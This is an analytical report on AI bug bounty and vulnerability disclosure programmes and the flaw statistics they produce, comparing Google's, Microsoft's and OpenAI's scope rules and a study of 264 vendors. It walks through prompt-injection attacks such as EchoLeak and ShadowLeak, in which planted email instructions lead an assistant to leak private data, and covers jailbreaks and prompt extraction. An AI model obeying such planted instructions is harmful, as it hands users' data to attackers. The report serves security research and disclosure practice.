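# What AI bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure data show about real weaknesses in AI products

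## How a weakness in an AI product becomes a statistic

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers for reports of flaws that meet its rules. Software companies have run such programmes for decades, and the large AI developers now run them for chatbots and assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to written prompts. Many companies also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how to report a flaw, with or without payment. Some of them, and some of the platforms that run programmes on their behalf, publish how many reports they received, what kinds of flaw were reported and how much was paid. These figures are among the best evidence outsiders have of where AI products fail. But many people make decisions about a flaw before it is counted, and following a single case helps to show how.

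Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and the Office programs that can search a user's email and files to answer questions. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found a flaw, which became known as EchoLeak, that could let an outsider steal data by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the email's instructions as though the user had typed them. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains private data. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking on anything.

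According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on the same product, although the victim had to click a link. That attack came to light in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

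### The steps in between

Even the weakness itself is hard to count. EchoLeak worked because three safeguards failed in a row: a filter that screens incoming text for injected instructions, another that strips outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule about which sites may supply images. That could count as one weakness or three. Microsoft gave the chain one identifier, but Reddy and Gujral sorted it by type of risk and placed it in five categories.

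Someone then has to look for the weakness. Researchers tend to choose products they can access, and ones where a find will pay well or make their name. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so it was an obvious target. A regional insurer's support chatbot probably isn't. Researchers who do look may still find nothing to report. If Aim's researchers had stopped one step earlier, they would have had a flaw that needs a user to click. If they had stopped before that, they would have had only a blocked attempt, which nobody reports. So when a product has no reported flaws, a reader can't tell whether it is secure or whether hardly anyone has tested it.

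A researcher who does find something has to report it, and this is harder than it sounds. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI flaw researchers they talked to didn't know what reporting options existed, those at OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, or which one suited a given flaw. Only 3 of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. Some people skip the official routes and post their jailbreaks on social media. (Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system of their own, so they have some reason to find the existing ones wanting, but anyone can check the differences between the forms.)

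A single weakness can also be counted more than once. Companies that receive a report don't pass it on to other developers by default, so a researcher whose trick works on five companies' models has to report it to each one. The weakness may then appear in five sets of figures, or in only one if the researcher stops after the first report.

Next, the company checks whether the report is in scope, meaning that the programme accepts that product and that kind of flaw. Scope rules alone can keep real, repeatable misbehaviour out of the statistics. Google, for example, sorts prompt attacks into four kinds and accepts only three in its bounty programme.

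The remaining reports go to triage, where someone checks whether each one is valid, new and serious. This is harder than usual with LLMs because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product) and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name. If triagers can't reproduce the behaviour, they may well close the report even when the flaw is real.

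The triager also looks for duplicates. If ten people report the same flaw, the triager rejects nine of the reports and the flaw counts once. That is the right way to count weaknesses, but it leaves out how many people found each one, which is useful because an attacker would probably also find a flaw that ten people found independently. A submission that passes these checks is a valid report, meaning the company or platform has accepted it as a real, in-scope flaw.

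Valid reports get a severity rating, a judgement of how much damage the flaw could do. The rating usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scorers can disagree about the same flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the EchoLeak entry in a public vulnerability database, lists a score of 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and one of 7.5 ("high") from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Both scorers agreed that the attack works over a network, is simple, and needs nothing from the victim, but they disagreed about whether the damage spreads beyond the component at fault and whether the attacker can alter data or only read it. A count of critical AI flaws therefore includes EchoLeak only if it uses Microsoft's score.

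Any payment comes after that. A valid report earns nothing under a disclosure policy that offers no rewards. Where companies do pay, the total depends on both their reward rates and what researchers find, so a company that doubles its rewards can double its payouts even if researchers find no more flaws than before.

Publication is the last step and is often optional. The company may add the case to a yearly total, or it may publish a security advisory, a public notice that describes a vulnerability in a named product or package and usually its fix. The case may also get a CVE, a public identifier for one specific vulnerability (EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711). CVE records usually also have a CWE label, which comes from a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

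Those labels can change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute last modified in August 2025, classifies EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection. The newer version at GCVE classifies it as CWE-74, a broader injection class. Someone counting command injection flaws in the summer of 2025 would have included EchoLeak, but someone using the newer record would not.

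A CWE label also doesn't show whether a language model was involved. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied GitHub advisories and found no standard field for this either, so they had to check the affected packages by hand. Searching the text isn't much more reliable. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak contains the phrase "Ai command injection" but not "prompt injection".

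### Why hosted services leave a thinner record

The maintainer of downloadable software can't fix a flaw directly on users' computers. They have to tell users which versions are affected and what to install instead, so the public notice is part of the fix. Copilot, ChatGPT and most other well-known assistants run on the company's own servers, so the company can fix a flaw there and customers may never know about it.

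In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft acknowledges that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. Gupta (2022) wrote in *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* that Microsoft's notifications were "as targeted as possible". This protects customers who still need time to act, but leaves outsiders nothing to count. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to do anything. It cited a new CVE rule that the bodies that assign identifiers "should" do so if a flaw could cause significant harm.

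EchoLeak received its public record under this newer practice, with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" and a dash in place of a version number. In a more recent Copilot entry, *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft tells users that the flaw is already fixed and that the record exists only "to provide further transparency". The description mentions command injection but doesn't make clear whether hidden instructions played any part.

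Only one company has made this promise, and it covers only critical flaws. Shifat and colleagues found 295 GitHub advisories mentioning LLM components between January 2025 and January 2026. Comparing that number with a handful of Copilot CVEs does not show that open-source AI tools are less secure than hosted ones.

### Injections, jailbreaks and bad content

The term "prompt injection" covers several different problems, so it matters which ones a statistic includes. The easiest way to tell them apart is by whose input causes the problem and who is harmed.

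| Kind of flaw | Where the input comes from | Boundary crossed | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer's instructions to the model | The developer; other people too, if the product can reach their data |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, through an email, web page or file that the model reads | The line between material to work on and orders to follow | The user, whose data and permissions the attacker borrows |
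| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's rules on what the model must refuse | Third parties, if someone acts on the output |
| Content issue (harmful, false or biased output) | Anyone, often with no attacker at all | No access or data boundary | Whoever relies on the output, or the people it describes |

EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection that lets a stranger take an employee's private data even though the employee did nothing wrong. When someone talks a chatbot into writing something offensive, the only result is usually offensive text on their own screen.

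The labels "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" overlap, and people disagree on how to use them. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them different techniques. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, and by 2025 it drew a clearer line between direct and indirect forms. If a platform announces that prompt injection reports have gone up, the total alone doesn't show whether the extra reports are about stolen email or about a model writing offensive text.

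### The OWASP categories

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common security risks. Its Top 10 for LLM applications is a vulnerability taxonomy, a classification of flaws that people use to sort reports and set priorities. OWASP draws on practitioners' judgement to rank it, so the order isn't a frequency table. The 2025 edition has these categories:

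- LLM01, Prompt Injection: input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend.
- LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure: the application exposes personal, confidential or proprietary data.
- LLM03, Supply Chain: the risk comes in through a compromised model, dataset, tool or software dependency.
- LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning: someone tampers with training or embedding data to change the model's behaviour.
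- LLM05, Improper Output Handling: other software uses the model's output without checking it.
- LLM06, Excessive Agency: the model has more autonomy or permissions than it should, and harmful actions follow.
- LLM07, System Prompt Leakage: the developer's hidden instructions get out, along with any secrets in them.
- LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses: flaws in the numerical indexes used for document search let data leak or let attackers manipulate results.
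- LLM09, Misinformation: the model produces false or misleading statements that look credible.
- LLM10, Unbounded Consumption: uncontrolled use exhausts resources or runs up a bill.

Some entries are not flaws in the ordinary sense. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret". By that standard, a leak matters only if the developer put something in the prompt that didn't belong there.

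OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it keeps the same ten categories but reorders eight of them and renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure". An entry's number can therefore mislead readers unless the edition is given. The sixth entry was sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025, and unbounded consumption in 2026. Shifat and colleagues used the 2025 numbers.

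### Reports are not attacks

A valid report shows that a researcher could cause harm, but not that anyone has done so in the real world. Longpre and colleagues reserve "incident" for a real-world event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. By that standard, EchoLeak counts as one report, one CVE and no known incidents.

The phrase "no known" deserves some suspicion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* describes ShadowLeak, a similar email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that worked when a user had connected the tool to Gmail. The attack sent the stolen data out from the service's side, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

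Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 OWASP list, for the third time running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach a public database and the count "understates the risk". That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in or if victims never noticed, and the count alone can't show which explanation is correct. Misinformation, by contrast, ranks among the top threats by incidents, yet a security bounty programme may refuse to accept reports of it.

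## What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI accept as a reportable flaw

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay outsiders who show how an attacker could use an AI product to steal someone else's data. They don't normally pay for false answers or, in their public programmes, for jailbreaks. Their rules for other flaws differ quite a lot, and all three companies have rewritten their rules since 2023, so a jump in one company's figures may come from a rule change and not from any change in its products.

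### Google

Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for AI reports in October of that year. For most kinds of attack, acceptance depended on whether there was a victim. Google accepted a prompt injection if the victim couldn't see it and it changed their account or assets, or if a tool used the model's response to make decisions that directly affected users. It excluded jailbreaks and false answers that people produced in their own sessions, and asked people to report those through a separate channel.

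Google applied much the same test to rarer attacks. Tampering with a model's training data counted only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data, so a poisoned model that only gave people bad advice did not qualify. Extracting training data counted only if the recovered text was sensitive and not public. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained something sensitive.

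At first Google handled these reports in its programme for "abuse risks", meaning features that can do unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. In early 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards of $100 to $13,337, depending on how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. The reward panel could treat one report as several bugs, or give several related reports a single reward, so the number of rewarded bugs depended partly on the panel's judgement.

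In October 2025 Google gave AI flaws a programme of their own. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes eight categories and quotes the managers' admission that the scope of the old AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The most serious category, "rogue actions", covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists other attacks that qualify:

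- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- extracting a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves
- manipulating a victim's AI environment in a way that lasts
- switching on server-side features without authorisation
- putting a service out of action persistently
- planting code on a Google site that could trick other users into giving up their details

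Google's rewards depend on both the product and the flaw. It pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a "flagship" product, such as Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a "standard" one, such as AI Studio. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 elsewhere. Bonuses for novelty and a good report can raise the top payment to $30,000. Other categories pay much less. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a limit of $5,000 for model theft, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the same limit for context manipulation, which is lasting interference with a victim's AI environment.

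News reports disagree about whether Google's new programme accepts prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both list it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and "alignment issues" (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend). TechRadar lists it among the flaws Google covers. These accounts can both be right if Google pays for what an injection does to a victim rather than for the injection itself. An email that makes Gemini leak a user's files would then qualify as data theft, but a direct prompt injection that only makes Gemini ignore its instructions in the researcher's own chat wouldn't qualify.

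That reading fits the categories, but it makes prompt injections harder to count, because Google could pay for dozens of indirect ones and publish a breakdown by category that doesn't include the term.

The October 2025 change also breaks any comparison of average payments. The highest standard reward went from $13,337 under the abuse rules to $20,000, and a single panel now pays whichever is higher under the abuse and security tables. Some AI flaws may not reach the new programme at all, since Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* notes that the Chrome browser's programme now has its own reward categories for AI features. ("VRP" stands for vulnerability reward program, Google's name for a bug bounty.)

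At the start of October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). This shouldn't affect reports about Gemini, but it could affect reports about AI software that Google publishes as open source. A fall in those reports at the end of 2026 wouldn't be a sign of better code.

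Google's *Expanding Transparency* also announces that the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more in the Google & Alphabet VRP, at least 30 days after the fix. The announcement doesn't mention the AI programme. If Google applies the rule there, readers will see individual cases of rogue actions and data theft, but probably none of context manipulation, because its $5,000 award would reach only $7,500 with a bonus proportional to the top award's. The published cases would then make the higher-paying flaws look more common than they are.

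### Microsoft

Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for AI flaws, which its staff use as a guide when triaging reports. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important, one level down, if the user has to click. By this table, EchoLeak was Critical, and the earlier email attack on the same product, which needed a click, was Important.

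Microsoft says extracting a system prompt is "not considered to be a vulnerability", but it rates getting a model to reveal another user's input as Important if that input is confidential. A researcher might type much the same request in both cases, such as asking the model to repeat the text it was given earlier, so whether the result counts as a vulnerability depends on whose text the model returns.

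Microsoft rates the severity of attacks on training data, or on the model itself, by how it has classified what the attacker obtains. Reconstructing records from training data is Important if the data is confidential, Moderate if it is "general" and Low if it is public. Stealing a confidential model is Critical, while copying a public one is Low. Outsiders often can't see those classifications, so they may not know how severe a finding is until Microsoft tells them.

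Microsoft doesn't give content issues a severity rating. It only decides whether each one is in scope for investigation. These issues range from offensive language and biased treatment to chemical or biological weapons instructions that aren't readily available to the public. A report of a model giving out such instructions could therefore prompt an urgent investigation without being counted as a Critical flaw.

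Payment comes under separate rules. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot and offers $100 to $30,000 for 14 types of flaw. Only two are specific to AI models. "Inference manipulation" includes prompt injection, and "inferential information disclosure" covers extracting training data, model weights or other users' inputs through the model. The other 12 are ordinary software flaws, such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run their code in someone else's browser. A list of valid Copilot reports could therefore contain many flaws unrelated to language models.

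The ordinary flaws also tend to pay better. A complete report of a Critical inference manipulation earns $8,000, against $12,000 for information disclosure, $20,000 for command injection and $30,000 for code injection. If a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest. Someone who steals data through a prompt injection therefore has a $4,000 reason to call it information disclosure and a $12,000 reason to call it command injection. Microsoft won't necessarily agree, but command injection is how it first classified EchoLeak in the public record. (An incomplete report earns a tenth as much, which also pushes researchers towards flaws they can demonstrate cleanly.)

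Microsoft's exclusions also shape the figures. It doesn't normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, content issues, or flaws that fit a pattern for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". The last exclusion is a sensible use of the budget, because Microsoft learns very little from the hundredth example of a known problem. But the more widespread a weakness is, the less a new example of it may earn, and researchers who know this will look elsewhere.

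Microsoft dates the changes to its Copilot bounty rules. It launched the programme in October 2023, raised the awards on 19 November 2024 and added new types of flaw to the award table on 21 January 2025. On 6 February 2025 it began to accept flaws rated Moderate and added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram to the programme. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* set the reward for a Moderate flaw at up to $5,000 and added the company's severity rules for online services to those for AI.

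In less than three months, Microsoft raised its payments and began paying for more kinds of flaw, for less severe flaws, and for flaws in more places. These changes would probably have increased the number of paid reports in 2025 even if Copilot's security had stayed the same. Microsoft also narrowed the program that year, removing Bing's search page from the scope in March and dropping a flaw type called "model manipulation" in September.

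The Copilot programme now covers third-party and open-source components of the service, but its revision history doesn't show when Microsoft added them. The latest entry, from 20 October 2026, only adds a reference to the requirements for a complete report. Reports outside the programme's scope may still earn an award under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, so the programme's total may leave out some flaws that Microsoft paid for.

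The consumer programme doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that EchoLeak attacked. Microsoft ran a dedicated programme for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026. It was open only to researchers taking part in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event, and it paid only for flaws rated Critical or Important. A cluster of Microsoft 365 Copilot reports from those weeks would reflect when Microsoft was offering money and to whom, and wouldn't be evidence that the product had become less secure.

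### OpenAI

OpenAI has two public programmes on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties for companies. The first, for security flaws, launched in April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

An earlier version of that programme's rules introduced the list of exclusions with "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." The content of prompts and responses was "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. This ruled out reports of getting ChatGPT to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. OpenAI told researchers not to send such findings through Bugcrowd, so even a total of all submissions shouldn't include them.

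The same rules excluded cases where the model only appeared to do something. A chatbot can print convincing output for a server command it never ran. ChatGPT can also run real Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment built for that purpose, and some researchers evidently mistook this for a break-in. OpenAI asked anyone who claimed to have escaped the sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the system, and explained what that output looks like from inside the sandbox. Conventional software rarely produces false evidence of its own vulnerability, so programmes for AI products have an extra source of invalid reports.

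OpenAI (2026) opened the second programme on 25 March for safety and abuse risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Much of the programme covers agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites or sending messages. OpenAI accepts an indirect prompt injection, which it calls "third party", if the attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

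The 50% test gives triagers a clear standard for a model that behaves differently from one run to the next. It also excludes attacks that would work well in practice. Suppose a hidden instruction succeeds one time in five. An attacker who emailed it to 50 people whose agents all read it could expect about ten successes, but the report would fail the test.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. If there are only a few, two equally dangerous flaws near the threshold can get different results by luck. For example, if triagers try an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack that works 40% of the time will pass about 37% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. One that works 60% of the time will fail about 17% of the time.

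The safety programme's total will also include more than model failures, because OpenAI accepts reports of ways to evade account bans or bypass its controls on automated use, which are closer to fraud prevention. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible issue with clear recommendations for dealing with it.

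Before March 2026, someone who hijacked an agent had to show a security impact on one of the services in scope. A programme now covers this kind of attack by name, so an increase in injection reports after that date could come from the new rules as much as from the spread of agents. OpenAI may also move a submission from one programme to the other, so an accurate count of injections would need figures from both, with each transferred report counted only once.

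OpenAI then raised its security rewards on 2 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a new maximum of $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the midpoint of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. In OpenAI's own example, the reward for a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. A demonstration that OpenAI can reproduce earns a 15% bonus.

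OpenAI will also apply the new rates to earlier reports it hadn't yet paid for and top up some rewards from the previous 30 days. Payouts for late 2026 will therefore include extra money for flaws that researchers found before the increase. The larger rewards should also attract more people, so the number of reports may rise, but that would probably take longer.

### Five findings under three sets of rules

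The table shows whether each of five hypothetical findings would count as a valid report in three companies' public bounty programmes: Google's for AI, Microsoft's for consumer Copilot and both of OpenAI's. It assumes the researcher can demonstrate every finding.

| Finding | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by indirect prompt injection, with no click | Yes, as theft of sensitive data | Yes, as a Critical flaw | Yes, if it works at least half the time |
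| System prompt extraction | Probably only if the prompt contains sensitive information | No | Unclear |
| Jailbreak | No | No, though Microsoft may investigate it as a content issue | No, outside private campaigns |
| False answer | No | No, though Microsoft may investigate some cases | No |
| Model extraction | Yes | Yes, and Critical if the model is confidential | Probably, as exposure of proprietary information |

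The data theft is the only case that all three companies definitely accept, though OpenAI attaches a condition. None of them accepts the jailbreak or the false answer. If these programmes report no misinformation and hardly any jailbreaks, that reflects their own rules about what counts.

Whether system prompt extraction counts as a reportable flaw can depend on how a company words its rules. Under Google's 2025 categories, extracting a prompt that contains secrets would presumably count as data theft. OpenAI accepts flaws that expose its "proprietary information" but doesn't say whether its system prompts qualify. OWASP gives this weakness its own category, but Microsoft's bounty figures probably contain almost no examples of it.

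Microsoft and Google both accept reports of model extraction, but they differ on what the researcher has to extract. Microsoft gives the example of a working imitation of a model, built only from the model's answers. Google's 2023 criteria required the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. The same imitation could therefore be a Critical flaw at Microsoft and out of scope at Google. Microsoft also sends flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so a weakness found through Copilot may be counted in OpenAI's figures.

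Microsoft includes false or misleading material in its list of content concerns, but describes it as content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". The most common kind of false answer probably falls outside even this category, because when a chatbot gets a train time wrong, neither the chatbot nor the person asking has that intent.

### The argument over exclusion

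Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the program. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, and it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

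OpenAI gave a similar reason in its earlier security rules, which said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It wanted reports of these issues to go to the people who could use them to improve the model. It also promised legal protection for good-faith research on model issues, though it wouldn't normally pay for that research.

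Google also has a practical reason, which is that even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes wasn't enough to reproduce a problem. Its staff couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken or the behaviour happened about once in a hundred tries. When Google announced the 2025 programme, it said a bounty isn't the right format for content issues and directed people to the feedback tools inside its products. It wants those reports to include details of the model and context, which would make the problems easier to reproduce.

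Google says academics and bug hunters consistently told it to "do more". They wanted a wider scope that included jailbreaks. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" but did not promise to accept them. It planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, including how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates.

The critics have a good case against some of these reasons. An attacker can reword a hidden instruction in an email as endlessly as a user can reword a jailbreak, and it's just as hard to tell when two such emails are the same attack. All three companies still accept indirect prompt injections, so they can tolerate duplicates and endless variants when there is a clear victim.

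The remaining argument is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a strong argument for rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine, but a much weaker one when the output helps the user hurt somebody else. OpenAI seems to accept this for at least one kind of harm, since it offers $50,000 in a private programme for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge. Setting the challenge in advance also largely solves the practical problems, because everyone knows what counts as success.

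Still, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are probably right not to pay for every jailbreak. If Google did, people could reword one trick a hundred times and submit each version, leaving triagers less time for flaws like EchoLeak. But the three companies could keep their bounty rules and still publish how many jailbreaks and false answers people report through the other channels.

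## What other AI vendors accept and refuse

Most AI vendors tell outsiders much less about reporting flaws than Google, Microsoft and OpenAI do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their rules.

The researchers chose vendors from product lists that Gartner, a technology research firm, maintains for corporate buyers. They used nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They then looked for each vendor's reporting rules on bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites list a security contact, and through web searches. They found 168 policy documents, some just an email address with a few lines of text, and found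 none for the other 96 companies. The team may have missed a few reporting channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

Forty-eight vendors explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which is a good result. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) One author then coded the rest. The score shows only that two people read the policies in a similar way, not that the vendors follow them.

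### Breached boundaries and bad output

The table shows how often vendors' policies list each of ten kinds of flaw as in scope or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user isn't authorised to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Information disclosure through unexpected model behaviour | 7 | 2 |
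| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, so if two vendors changed their position on prompt injection, the split would go from 10–4 to 8–6. The paper's percentages are also slightly inconsistent (the acceptance rate for harmful output is 42% in one place and 45% in another), so the counts are safer to use. More than half of the mentions are of model providers, so the table is a better guide to their rules than to those of the many smaller companies that build on their models.

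Vendors usually accept flaws that they define by the boundary breached, but often refuse those that they define by the bad output produced. In the paper's full list, flaws that break a general security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, are in scope 29 times and out of scope 3 times. Attacks on the model itself are in scope 40 times and out of scope 18 times, and jailbreaks make up 8 of those 18 refusals. Problems with what the product generates are in scope 25 times and out of scope 25 times.

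Even that last figure probably overstates vendors' willingness to accept content issues. It includes information disclosure, which is a breach of a data boundary, and "harmful/insecure output", which seems to combine offensive text with output that other software uses without checking. Using unchecked output is an ordinary security problem, and Glean, a workplace search company, lists "insecure output handling" among the attacks it accepts. Some of the ten acceptances in that row may therefore have nothing to do with harmful content.

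A "yes" in the table can also come with conditions. Asana, which makes work-management software, will consider a prompt injection only if it has a measurable security impact, "not just manipulating the AI model". Google may now list prompt injection as out of scope but pay for reports of the data theft that results. A vendor with that policy would be on the opposite side of the 10–4 split from Asana while rewarding much the same reports.

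The most common reason vendors give for refusing AI flaws is that the researcher can't show enough impact, which eight of them cite. Seven say the model is behaving as expected, five cite problems with reproducing the behaviour and four say the risk is low. Only two say that they can't patch the flaw, although that argument is prominent in what Google and OpenAI have written about jailbreaks.

Piao and colleagues support the usual approach by arguing that nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. On this view, AI flaws need no special rules. If a product leaks customer data, the vendor should fix it whether the cause is a prompt injection or a decades-old database bug, and what people write with the product is a separate matter.

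The comparison with a spell checker works quite well when a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get a rude poem, but badly when the model itself produces abuse the reader never asked for, because a spell checker doesn't write the message. Piao and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI flaws need new rules because a company may have to retrain a model to fix one. They don't settle the question, but they recommend that vendors track content problems even if they exclude them from their bounty programmes.

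Few bounty programmes appear to pay less for AI flaws than for conventional ones. Of the 33 programmes with public information on AI rewards, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one. So a researcher who could find either kind had little financial reason to avoid AI at most of these companies, provided the flaw was in scope.

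### Silence is more common than refusal

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into proactive, silent and restrictive profiles. The 46 proactive vendors acknowledge AI flaws and give people a way to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary rules, often as a bare list. The remaining eight send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

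OpenAI was in that last group when the study's data ended in August 2025, but it has since opened its safety bounty. The classification is therefore out of date for one of the most important vendors in the sample.

The silent group is the largest, with 115 vendors whose rules don't address AI flaws. These vendors may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI rules but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 silent vendors use bounty platforms whose submission forms offer AI categories, so a researcher can label a report as an AI flaw without knowing whether the company will accept it.

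The name "restrictive" is misleading for most of the 103 vendors in the third group. Ninety-six are simply the companies with no reporting channel, and only seven have a channel but refuse AI reports. One of those seven, the digital bank Nubank, describes its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary. Saying that 39% of vendors are restrictive makes it sound as though they have considered AI flaws and rejected them, when most have no published process for any kind of flaw. (The counts don't fit together perfectly, either. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, although the study says 48 vendors mention AI flaws.)

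Leaving AI out of a disclosure policy probably still reduces the number of reports. Nearly two thirds of the policies that mention AI give a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the others. Policies that mention AI are also more than twice as likely to include a safe harbour, a promise of some legal protection for people who test in good faith. Only 18% of the other policies have one. A researcher who finds a prompt injection at a company whose policy doesn't mention AI has to guess whether the company will pay, reply or threaten to sue, and may decide to test something else.

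Many AI applications run on another company's model, so a researcher who finds a weakness may not know which company to report it to. Piao and colleagues found AI disclosure programmes at 48% of model providers but only 17% of other vendors. A weakness in a small company's product could therefore be counted in the model provider's figures or not counted at all.

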